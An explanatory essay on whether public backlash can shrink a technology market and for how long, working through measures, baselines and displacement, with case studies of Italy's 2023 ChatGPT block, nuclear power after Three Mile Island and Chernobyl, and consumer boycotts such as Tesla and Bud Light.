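# Can public backlash shrink an AI market, and for how long?

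## The question and the terms it needs

A public backlash against a technology is organised or widespread opposition to it through protest, refusal to buy, lawsuits, votes or pressure on officials. Nuclear power, genetically modified food, camera drones and face recognition have all faced one, and artificial intelligence (AI) is facing one in 2026. How angry people are is a separate question from whether their opposition makes a market smaller, and for how long. A market here means the deployment of a technology and the investment in it, within a stated place and period.

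In the United States in late 2026, public opinion and AI activity are moving in opposite directions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll in which 64% of adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reported more than 300 local moratoriums on data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers. (A moratorium is a temporary halt to approvals, construction or use, by law or in practice.) Yet *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reported that spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, 93.9% above the year before. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that substantially more adults were using chatbots than in the summer of 2024, and that majorities thought AI was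 advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, paired the same two findings in its headline.

These findings are compatible because a person can dislike the pace of AI and still use it, particularly at work, where the employer often chooses the tools. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of the American workplace, 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year as of August 2026. Among employees of organisations that had adopted it, those whose managers actively supported its use were 1.7 times as likely to use it a few times a week or more. A small number of companies order the data centers, and their plans do not depend directly on opinion polls. Public opinion can therefore affect the market only through some intermediate step.

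### Two meanings of "shrink"

A market shrinks in absolute size when customers buy fewer units or investors put in less money than before. It can also keep growing but fall short of its baseline, the estimated path it would have taken without the backlash. A market that grows by 20% in a year when it would otherwise have grown by 50% is larger than it was but a fifth smaller than it would have been. People who argue about whether a backlash "worked" are often each using a different one of these two comparisons.

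The near-doubling of data center construction rules out an absolute fall in national spending so far. It doesn't show whether the shortfall against the baseline is large, small or zero, because nobody can observe the baseline or infer it from the growth figure.

Tesla's sales in the United States show how far apart the two measures can be. Sales rose until mid-2022 and then levelled off, and by mid-2025 the company was heading for a second year of decline. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this came from buyers' reactions to the political activity of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, after he bought Twitter in October 2022. Monthly new-car registrations by county showed that Tesla purchases had been rising faster in counties with more Democratic voters before that month, and that the pattern then reversed. From the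 break in that trend, they estimated that without those reactions Tesla would have sold between 1 and 1.26 million more cars from October 2022 to April 2025, or 67% to 83% more than it did. The absolute decline in sales was modest, and far smaller than this estimated shortfall.

The estimate may also be too big. *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that industry analysts were sceptical, because the estimate implies a baseline of roughly a million cars a year, when Tesla's best actual year in the United States, 2023, came to about 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales and was building the capacity to deliver them. Those plans show that Tesla could have made the cars, but they don't show that people would have bought them. The comparison between counties does remove the effect of anything that hit all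 of them alike, such as a national rise in interest rates. But it remains uncertain whether the old trend in Democratic counties would have continued, and any baseline built by extending a trend has this weakness.

The answer also depends on how the market is defined. Gillingham and colleagues found that buyers who turned away from Tesla switched almost one-for-one to other electric and hybrid cars, raising sales of those cars by 17% to 22%. The shift reduced Tesla's sales but hardly changed the size of the combined market for electric and hybrid cars.

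### Five routes from opinion to a market

The most familiar way backlash shrinks a market is that customers refuse to buy. In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and many conservative drinkers stopped buying it. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, estimate that sales fell 28% over the next three months, and by more in mainly Republican counties. Refusing is easiest when a close substitute is on the same shelf. Liaukonyte made this point early in the boycott, in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), noting that an earlier boycott of the food company Goya had hurt sales of its beans, which other brands also sell, more than sales of its adobo seasoning, which has fewer rivals.

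Sellers or large buyers can also withdraw, which removes the choice for customers who never objected. The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS pharmacy's discontinuance of tobacco sales on cigarette purchasing (2012-2014)*, used household purchase records and shop sales data to track what smokers bought afterwards. Smokers in the affected states bought an average of 0.14 fewer packs (about three cigarettes) a month over eight months, according to the summary in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Consumers buy fewer cigarettes after CVS stops selling them*. CVS paid for the study and its employees carried it out, so the company had an interest in finding an effect. Even so, the effect they found was small, and smokers can usually buy cigarettes at another shop.

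Some activities need permission from a town, county or state, which can refuse it. *People over Profits*, a study of American shops that gave up tobacco, notes that 111 cities and counties had banned its sale close to schools. Opponents can use this route without a national majority if they have a majority on one council, or a planning board that would rather avoid a fight. However, a refusal applies only within that authority's boundaries.

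National law reaches further, as when South Africa banned all tobacco sales for five months in 2020. For *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal*, van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek (2022) surveyed smokers before, during and after the ban and found that most carried on smoking. The country already had a large illicit trade, which a ban on legal sales does not shut down. The government was responding to Covid-19, not a public campaign against tobacco, so the example shows how a legal restriction works but not whether a backlash can produce one.

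The least visible way backlash can shrink a market is by making capital more expensive. Lenders who expect protests, lawsuits or a change in the law charge more interest to cover the risk. A developer who borrows $1 billion pays $60 million a year in interest at 6% and $80 million at 8%. Some projects that make sense at the lower rate do not at the higher one, so they are never built, even though no official refused them.

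Everyday examples of this are hard to find. The closest is again Bud Light, though it fits only loosely. The Marketing Accountability Standards Board, an industry body, calculated that the stock market value of the brewer, AB InBev, fell by about $4.3 billion in the month after the campaign, or by $7.5 billion relative to a benchmark that rose over the same weeks. A company with a lower share price raises less money from each new share it issues. But the fall may only reflect the beer sales that shareholders expected AB InBev to lose, in which case including it would count the customers' refusal twice.

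The routes affect one another. A county that refuses a permit delays a project, the delay worries the lenders, and a large customer who sees both may sign with somebody else. An estimate that measures each route's effect separately and adds the results will count some of the same loss twice.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a region would have opened ten new plants by 2030 if nobody had objected, but opened only six. The gross loss is the gap between that baseline of ten and actual activity in the place where the opposition acted, which is four plants. The significance of that loss depends on what happened to those four plants.

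If nobody ever builds them, there or anywhere else, the contraction is lasting. How long a decline lasts matters as much as how deep it is. Liaukonyte told MPR News that earlier boycotts had followed a single news cycle, rising from nothing to a peak and back within two to three weeks, with no long-run effect on sales. An analyst who measured sales at the peak of one of these boycotts would have recorded a steep decline that was gone by the following month.

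If the region opens all ten plants, but the last in 2034, the outcome is a delay, meaning the market reaches a given size later than it would have on its baseline. In 2030 a delay looks the same as a lasting contraction, with six plants running and four missing. To tell them apart, one must wait or find evidence of what the developers have done in the meantime, such as whether they kept the land or sold it. A delay can still hurt those who wanted the plants and help opponents who wanted time to write safety rules.

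If four plants open across the border because the region turned them away, they have been displaced. The region's gross loss is still four plants, but the net loss, which is the gross loss minus the displaced activity, is zero. Activity can also move to another firm or buyer without crossing a border, as it did when Tesla's lost customers bought other electric cars. Displacement is a success for someone who objected to having the plant next door, but close to a failure for someone who objected to the technology itself.

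A backlash may also change who sells and who buys while the total stays much the same. This overlaps with displacement in a case like Tesla's, but it can happen without anyone blocking a sale. If opposition brings long hearings and expensive legal advice, a large company can absorb the cost but a small one may give up, so a region might get its ten plants from two owners instead of seven. Buyers can change too, for instance if households lose interest in a product and government agencies take their place. A count of units sold won't show either change.

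Real cases mix these outcomes. Of the four missing plants, one might open late, two might move and one might vanish.

### The technologies

Five earlier cases offer comparisons for AI, and they differ in what people could refuse and who did the buying.

Nuclear power stations generate electricity using the heat from splitting uranium atoms. Opponents feared accidents, radioactive waste and the link with nuclear weapons. They organised on a large scale in the United States and Western Europe during the 1970s. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) each brought new waves of opposition.

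Consumer drones are small remote-controlled aircraft, usually with four rotors and a camera, sold to hobbyists, photographers and small businesses. Sales to the public grew quickly in the 2010s, and people began to complain about spying on neighbours, noise and near misses with airliners. American officials later objected that drones from DJI, the dominant manufacturer and a Chinese company, might expose sensitive data to the Chinese government.

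Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists inserted or altered in a laboratory, most often so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. From the late 1990s, opposition was strongest in Europe, where shoppers and campaigners worried about food safety, harm to wildlife and seed companies gaining power over farmers.

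Facial recognition software measures the features of a face in an image and looks for a match among stored photographs. Police forces use it to identify suspects, and some use it to scan passing crowds. It is the main form of biometric surveillance, which means identifying or tracking people by bodily features. Civil liberties groups in the United States campaigned against it in the late 2010s, citing the loss of anonymity in public and higher error rates for women and people with darker skin. The protests over the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 gave their case a much larger audience.

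Some consumer products use the same technique. Photo services use it to suggest the names of friends, and glasses could use it to identify a stranger in the street. Critics objected that companies were storing measurements of people's faces without asking. Complaints to regulators about Facebook's name suggestions began in 2011, and American users were suing over them by 2015.

The technology now in question is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the data centers and firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that produce them. A single general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software or answer a medical question. The objections to frontier AI are unusually varied. Quinnipiac University found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Other opponents worry about losing control of the systems, or about the electricity and water that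 a data center near their home would use.

Frontier AI models need data centers for both training and use. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Answering each user's question then takes more computing. The chips sit in large buildings that need land, cooling, a grid connection and usually a permit, so data centers are the part of frontier AI that a county board can most easily stop. Stopping one doesn't give the board control over the model, because residents can still use a model that runs in another state or on another continent.

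## Choosing a measure and a baseline

A county board can reject a data center without reducing its residents' use of AI, so anyone estimating the effect of a backlash has to decide what to measure before building a baseline.

### What to count

A stock is the amount of something that exists at one moment, such as the number of reactors running. A flow is the amount that arrives or leaves over a period, such as the number of reactors that power companies order in a year. Opposition usually affects the flow first. If a country with 50 reactors and ten more under construction stops ordering today, the stock can climb to 60 before retirements bring it down, and someone who counts only running reactors could believe for years that the protests had failed. The drawback of flows is that they fluctuate. A country that orders two reactors one year and none the next may just be between orders.

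Deployment and investment can also move in opposite directions. The rise in data center construction in 2026 is a rise in investment. It reflects what a few large companies expect to need years from now, so it could continue for a while even if customers began to leave. Conversely, people can use existing data centers more heavily while lenders refuse to finance new ones.

Announcements are a poor guide to what developers build. A developer may ask three counties for permission to build one data center and go ahead in whichever agrees. If the other two refuse, a tally of blocked data centers goes up by two, even though the developer built everything it planned. Counting completed buildings avoids this problem, but buildings are finished years after developers decide to build them, and the count misses any project that a developer dropped before announcing it.

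Revenue is often easier to find than the number of units sold, because listed companies publish it. But revenue depends on price as well as quantity. If the price of a drone halves and the number sold rises by 50%, revenue falls by a quarter, and an analyst could mistakenly blame privacy complaints for the fall. A backlash can even raise revenue, if legal costs and delays push prices up enough to outweigh the drop in units sold.

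The best measure depends on the objection. For a resident who dislikes the noise of a data center, the best measure is the number of data center buildings nearby. For someone worried about dangerous models, it is closer to the computing power that developers can use anywhere in the world. In either case, it is safer to choose the measure before looking at the results, because a researcher who tries enough measures will usually find one that fell.

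Commercial "market size" reports are weak evidence, so they don't remove the need to choose a measure and a baseline. Research companies sell them for most technologies, with headline figures such as a market worth $5 billion and growing by 15% a year. One company may count only facial recognition software while another adds cameras and installation, so their totals can differ widely without either being wrong. Many firms in a young market are private and publish no sales figures, so the research company has to estimate them, often by a method it doesn't explain in the free summary. Its customers may also prefer a large number, particularly if they are raising money.

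The forecasts in these reports are especially easy to misuse as baselines. If a 2018 forecast was too optimistic, later sales will fall short of it even if nobody protested. Comparing an old edition with a new one is also unreliable if the company changed its definition of the market in between. Figures collected for another purpose, such as vehicle registrations, building permits or audited accounts, are usually more reliable.

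### The arithmetic of loss and delay

With a measure in hand, the sums are short. Write B for the baseline and A for actual activity in the place where people objected. The gross loss is:

G = B − A

Write M for the displaced activity. Leakage is the share of the gross loss that moved:

L = M / G

The net loss is what remains:

G − M = G(1 − L)

With a baseline of 100, actual activity of 60 and displaced activity of 30, G is 40, L is 0.75 and the net loss is 10. Displaced activity should include only activity that moved. If the neighbouring region grew by 50 but would have grown by 20 anyway, only 30 of that growth was displaced. Measuring leakage therefore requires a second baseline for the region that received the activity.

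A 10% error in the baseline, in either direction, can change the conclusion. If the true baseline in this example were 90, the gross loss would be 30, all of it would have moved, and the net loss would be zero. If it were 110, the net loss would be 20, twice the estimate.

Delay needs its own formula, because its size in any given year depends on how fast the market is growing. Take a market that multiplies by a factor g each year, and hold it back by d years. At any later date it has the size it would otherwise have had d years earlier, which is g^(−d) times the baseline. The shortfall, as a share of the baseline, is:

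1 − g^(−d)

A half-year delay leaves a market 29% below its baseline if the market doubles every year (g = 2), but only 2.4% below if it grows by 5% a year (g = 1.05).

| Yearly growth | 3 months late | 6 months late | 1 year late | 2 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (g = 1.05) | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| 20% (g = 1.2) | 4.5% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| 100% (g = 2) | 15.9% | 29.3% | 50% | 75% |

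The formula can also convert a shortfall into a delay. A market that is 10% below its baseline is about eight weeks behind if it doubles every year, but more than two years behind if it grows by 5% a year. A large percentage shortfall in a fast-growing market may therefore mean only a short delay. The formula assumes that the market keeps growing at its old rate after the delay. The gap closes if developers hurry to catch up, and widens if the delay drives some of them out of business.

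### Four ways to build a baseline

The simplest baseline extends the earlier trend. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) compares forecasts of this general kind with methods that rely on a comparison group. A forecast uses only a place's own past, so it can work even when the event has affected every other place too. But like the Tesla estimate, it assumes that the old trend would have continued, which becomes harder to defend as the forecast gets longer.

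That assumption is less reliable for new technologies, because their growth tends to slow once the easiest customers have signed up. Imagine sales of 20, 40 and 80 in three successive years, followed by a protest and sales of 110. If sales would have doubled again without the protest, the baseline is 160 and the loss is 50. If growth would have slowed to 50% without the protest, the baseline is 120 and the loss is 10.

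Comparing a place that had a backlash with a similar place that didn't can correct for a slowdown that happens everywhere. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second place from the change in the first over the same period. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three assumptions behind it: the two places would have changed by the same amount without the event (parallel trends), nobody acted on the event before it happened (no anticipation), and events in one place did not affect the other (no spillover). Developers who expect a moratorium can break the second assumption by rushing to start projects before it begins, which raises the "before" figure and makes the later fall look steeper.

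Displacement breaks the third assumption. Suppose the region in the earlier example has a neighbour of the same size, and both start at 80 and would reach 100 without the backlash. The backlash leaves the first region at 60, a change of −20, and 30 units move next door, where activity reaches 130, a change of +50. Difference-in-differences puts the loss at 70 because it counts the displaced activity twice, once when it leaves the first region and again when it arrives in the second. The true gross loss is 40, and the net loss across both regions is 10.

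This happens with ordinary goods. After Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people shopped across the boundary, as *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) recounts. Researchers often choose neighbours for comparison because they resemble the place with the new policy, but neighbours are also where displaced activity is most likely to go. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) therefore tightens the first assumption, requiring the trends to be parallel when neither place has the policy or is exposed to it from elsewhere. A more distant comparison region is less likely to receive displaced activity, but it may also be less similar to the region with the policy.

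Where no single place is similar enough, a weighted mix of several may be, an approach called the synthetic control method. For example, 50% of one region, 30% of another and 20% of a third might together have followed almost the same path as the region with the backlash for ten years before it began. The mix then serves as the baseline afterwards. The method assumes that the match would have lasted without the backlash, which is more believable after ten years of matching than after two. Sometimes no mix fits. The method also needs regions that the backlash hasn't reached. *Bayesian shrinkage priors* notes signs of spillovers, or effects on nearby areas, even in two of the standard applications, German reunification and California's tobacco control programme. Celli and colleagues conclude that forecasts can be more credible than either comparison method when spillovers are widespread or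 hard to trace, at least over short periods.

Share prices can also provide a baseline. In an event study, a researcher estimates how a company's shares usually move with the rest of the market, uses that to predict their return over the days around an announcement, and treats the difference between the actual and predicted return as the effect of the news. This method gives results quickly because investors react to what they expect, before sales change. But it covers only companies with traded shares, and it measures expected profit rather than how much a technology is used.

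The prediction is also less reliable over long periods and in volatile markets. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that event studies work well over a few days when the events fall at random times, because small errors in the model then hardly matter. The errors accumulate over months, and they become large immediately when the whole market is moving sharply. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study that had found that political connections raised companies' share prices after a new Treasury Secretary was announced in the 2008 crisis, when daily returns exceeded 6% on several of the days studied. The effect disappeared when they used a synthetic comparison instead.

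### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy provided a small natural experiment in spring 2023, meaning an event that affects one group but not a similar one, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the next day OpenAI cut off access to its chatbot ChatGPT there. Shortly before the order, a security flaw exposed some users' chat histories to others. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order was an urgent and temporary measure while the authority investigated.

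The Garante published its conditions on 12 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, ask users to confirm their age, and let people object to the use of their data in training, among other things. Chan (2023) reported on 28 April that OpenAI had met the demands and ChatGPT was back. The legal dispute lasted much longer than the block. In March 2026 an Italian court overturned a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed in 2024 (Newman, *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, 2026).

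In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky looked for an effect on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, by comparing about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The drop disappeared over the next three working days, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change at any point.

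Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and used four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italian users resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes. The halving of output in the first paper applied to one measure and one group over two days, so it is not a good summary of the block's effects.

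A longer window gives a third result. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the block, four during it and four after. Italian output, measured as the total of new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower during the block, or about half a percent when spread over a whole year. In the four weeks after the service returned, output was not significantly different from its level before the block. The newest users' output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered by the end of the 16 weeks.

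Italian output was 7.9% lower in the first week, almost back to normal in the third and 7.4% lower again in the fourth, so it is hard to say whether programmers were adapting. Some of the disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky may come from the choice of measure. Their main test asked whether a programmer had produced anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted actions, so only the second measure would register a drop from six changes to five. The choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted actions too. The length of the window and the choice of comparison countries probably matter as well.

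Some Italians also bypassed the block. A virtual private network (VPN) lets a user appear to be in another country, and the Tor network hides where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic comparison built from other EU countries to estimate that an index of Google searches about VPNs was 52 points above its baseline on the first working day after the block, and 21 points above it on average over the week. Use of Tor "bridges", entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%. These figures show that people looked for a way back to ChatGPT, but they don't measure leakage, because they don't show how many sessions the block stopped or how many resumed by another route.

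Switching to a rival service would also have been leakage. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe the chatbots Claude and Bard as still accessible in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues report that Bard did not launch in Europe until July 2023 and Claude did not until May 2024. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available. If programmers had switched to it in large numbers, output should have held up better in the programming languages it supported, but Bonabi and colleagues found no such pattern.

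The share-price results are larger and harder to interpret. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and the United Kingdom by industry, size and profitability. They then compared industries whose work ChatGPT could most readily do, such as information and professional services, with the rest. Over the four weeks, the exposed Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse than this comparison implied, and they did not rebound notably in the two months after the service returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have shaken investors' confidence in how Italy would treat AI.

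More than half of that 9% comes from the comparison group. Among the matched companies abroad, shares in the exposed industries beat the others by 4.7%, and the estimate assumes that Italian shares would otherwise have done the same. The study also measures a single event over four weeks, which is close to the situation Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu warn about. A simpler comparison of exposed industries with the rest within Italy showed a gap of only 1.5% over the first three days. In the study's favour, exposed companies did not fall behind when the credit rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022, so they don't seem to suffer more than others from every piece of bad national news.

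Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole, but *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) cites their work as showing a market-wide loss of 1.3% to 1.8% within a week. The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), covers financial analysts and trading costs and does not include the 9% figure. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

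The block was not a response to public protest. "No one asked the Italian regulatory agency to ban ChatGPT," Jeremy Bertomeu said in *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023). This makes the effect easier to measure, because a sudden order leaves people little time to anticipate it, but the case shows only what an interruption does to a market, not how opposition produces one. In March 2023 ChatGPT had been public for four months and few organisations could have come to depend on it, whereas by August 2026 more than half of American employees were using AI at work. A similar block today would interrupt far more work, though users would also have many more services to switch to.

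## Separating opposition from cost and demand in nuclear power

Opposition to nuclear power built up over more than a decade, unlike Italy's sudden block on ChatGPT. Over the same period, construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so any shortfall against the baseline has several possible causes. The next step, attribution, is to estimate how much of the shortfall opposition explains.

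The common account is that one accident did the most to stall the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. On 28 March 1979, a pump failure, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. People within 16 km received an average radiation dose of about 0.08 millisieverts, compared with about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources in Europe, according to Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*. The public reacted much more strongly than the dose would suggest. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident turned Americans against nuclear energy and led to a de facto moratorium on new plants. They estimate that the United States could otherwise have had about 200 more reactors today.

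### Orders and cancellations

A change of mind about nuclear power should show up in reactor orders before it shows up in the number of working reactors. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 38 orders in 1972, 42 in 1973 and 28 in 1974, and its yearly figures add up to 246 from 1953 to the end of 1974. The *Annual Energy Review 2011* puts the total ever ordered at 259, which leaves only 13 for the next 37 years. About 95% of all American orders therefore came more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident. New orders had ceased by 1979, as Benson (2019) notes in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*.

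Many companies were also abandoning reactors they had already ordered. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey (2013) asks on his website, *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, and gives the short answer as "no".

The other 60% of cancellations came after the accident, and Poberejsky and Gex reply that these were more serious. Companies cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. A company loses little by cancelling an order before construction starts, but abandoning a half-built plant means writing off much of the money already spent. This is the best evidence that the accident itself did damage.

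It is still hard to say how much the 1979 Three Mile Island accident contributed to the rise in cancellations during construction. A reactor ordered in 1973 might have been only on paper in 1977 and half built in 1982, so these cancellations would probably have risen even without the accident. Borrowing was also expensive in the early 1980s.

Another problem with the estimate of 200 missing reactors is that it implies a baseline of roughly 300, since the United States had 104 working reactors in 2011. That is more than companies had ever ordered, so they would have had to start ordering again in large numbers soon after 1979. Poberejsky and Gex compared the United States with a synthetic control made up of other countries, but the shortfall in American orders between 1975 and 1978 would have left a gap between them in the 1980s even without an accident.

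### Demand, interest and construction costs

Demand is the first alternative explanation. Csereklyei, citing Charles Ebinger, reports that demand for large plants that run around the clock grew by 6% to 7% a year in the 1960s, and that this growth ended after the oil crisis of 1973–74. Higher energy prices led people to use less energy and buy more efficient equipment.

A change in demand growth has a large effect on an industry that plans ten years ahead. If demand grows by 7% a year, a company needs almost twice as much capacity in ten years, but at 2% a year it needs only 22% more. A company that ordered reactors expecting 7% growth and then saw growth fall to 2% would have too many on order, even if all its customers liked nuclear power.

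Interest rates fit the timing less well. Inflation in the United States was already high in 1973, but Csereklyei notes that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) began to rise only in 1979 and stayed high through the 1980s. So real rates can't explain why orders collapsed in 1975, though they may explain some later cancellations. High inflation may have done harm earlier, because it raised both construction budgets and the rates lenders quoted.

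Construction times also rose, from an average of seven years for plants licensed between 1965 and 1970 to 11 years for those licensed between 1973 and 1977, according to the Energy Information Administration. Costs rose sharply over the same period, occasionally to ten times the budget, according to Csereklyei. Part of the reason was that four companies supplied American reactors and about 20 engineering firms adapted the designs for different customers, as Benson (2022) describes in *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. France had one supplier and one state-owned customer, so its builders could reuse what they had learned.

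Delay and interest rates make each other worse. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion to build, the owner borrows the money in equal instalments at the end of each year, and interest builds up until the plant opens:

| | 7 years to build | 11 years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 5% interest | $1.16 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 10% interest | $1.36 billion | $1.68 billion |

The longer schedule alone adds $0.13 billion and the higher rate alone adds $0.19 billion, but together they add $0.52 billion. The remaining $0.20 billion arises only when both happen. If protesters caused the delay and the central bank caused the high rates, any division of that $0.20 billion between them would depend on an arbitrary rule.

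### Comparing countries

Csereklyei studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, because American figures alone can't separate the effects of an accident from those of everything else that happened in the United States around 1979. The study measured how much generating capacity each country began building each year. It controlled for the country's energy use and construction starts in the previous year, and for lasting differences between countries.

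Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on nuclear construction worldwide. The estimate was −0.02 on a logarithmic scale, far from statistically significant. The estimate for the 1986 Chernobyl accident was −0.82, or −0.54 after allowing for a steady downward trend, and both figures were significant. The −0.82 estimate corresponds to a fall of about 56% in the capacity under construction each year, although Csereklyei interprets it as meaning that 82% more capacity would have been under construction without the accident.

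Both percentages are less exact than they look. Each case is one country in one year, and in at least half of them nobody began building a reactor. Zero has no logarithm, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure, and the size of the result depends partly on that choice. The analysis also left out plants that companies abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island, where an effect of the accident would be easiest to see.

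The effect of Chernobyl faded in some countries. Csereklyei writes in the abstract that this took ten to thirty years, although the data stop 23 years after the accident. In the country-level results, the effect ended after nine years in China, 13 in India and 19 in South Korea. It was still present in 2009 in Belgium, Canada, France and Germany, among others. However, France got 65% to 70% of its electricity from nuclear power by the mid-1980s, and Csereklyei thinks it may simply have had enough reactors. The effect did not last longer in countries whose capitals were closer to Chernobyl.

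These durations are rough. Csereklyei ran 30,504 versions of the analysis for each country, varying how long each accident's effect lasted, and kept the version that fitted best. A search that wide will turn up some patterns by chance. In one result, a little-known 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland appeared to hold back construction in China until 2004. Csereklyei calls such findings highly questionable.

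For the United States, the same search found a very large effect from Three Mile Island that lasted until the data ended, and none from Chernobyl. This is mostly because no company began building a reactor there for about 30 years after 1979. An accident in 1986 couldn't reduce construction starts that were already at zero. The result also can't separate Three Mile Island from any other lasting change that began in about 1979.

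Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, give Chernobyl a much larger role. Their preliminary paper covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They measured the yearly change in the number of working reactors and compared the years before the accident with the years after. They also split the countries by how democratic they were in 1985. The table shows the estimated change after Chernobyl, in reactors per country per year:

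| Countries | Basic comparison | Allowing for income per person | Allowing for each country's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | 0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

In the basic comparison, growth slowed only in the democracies. When Makarin and colleagues allowed for income or for trends, it slowed in the other countries too, though by less. The evidence that growth slowed more in democracies is therefore stronger than the evidence that it didn't slow elsewhere.

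Makarin and colleagues then multiplied 0.30 by 34 countries and 38 years to estimate that Chernobyl had led to 389 fewer reactors worldwide. Their data include only 363 working reactors in 1985, so the estimate depends on the growth of earlier decades continuing for almost forty more years. If growth would have slowed even without Chernobyl, the true loss is smaller.

### Why the count of working reactors misleads

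Counting working reactors also dates the slowdown too late. A country might order four reactors a year until 1975 and then stop because demand has slowed. If each takes 11 years to build, four a year enter service until 1986 and none after that. An analyst comparing the years before and after 1986 would find four fewer new reactors a year and blame Chernobyl, even though the accident had no effect in this example.

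The real American figures look much like this. Companies had placed 95% of their reactor orders by the end of 1974, and reactors licensed between 1973 and 1977 took an average of 11 years to build, so deliveries were bound to dwindle in the second half of the 1980s. The number of working reactors rose from 42 in 1973 to a peak of 112 in 1990, more than a decade after new orders dried up. The plants still under construction in 1986 were left over from a boom that had ended in the mid-1970s. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) mistakenly concluded from charts by Makarin and colleagues that Chernobyl had ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States.

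An accident can quickly slow the arrival of new reactors if it delays plants that are nearly finished. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier summary of the same research, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The evidence for such delays is mixed. Benson (2022) found that major accidents affected building times, but cites a 2016 study by Csereklyei and others that found no significant effect from Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

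A simple before-and-after comparison also picks up everything else that changed in the mid-1980s. Oil prices collapsed in 1985–86, which made other fuels more attractive. Csereklyei tested oil prices and found no significant effect on construction starts, but Makarin and colleagues' basic comparison doesn't adjust for them. It also doesn't adjust for each year separately, which would remove shocks that affected every country equally.

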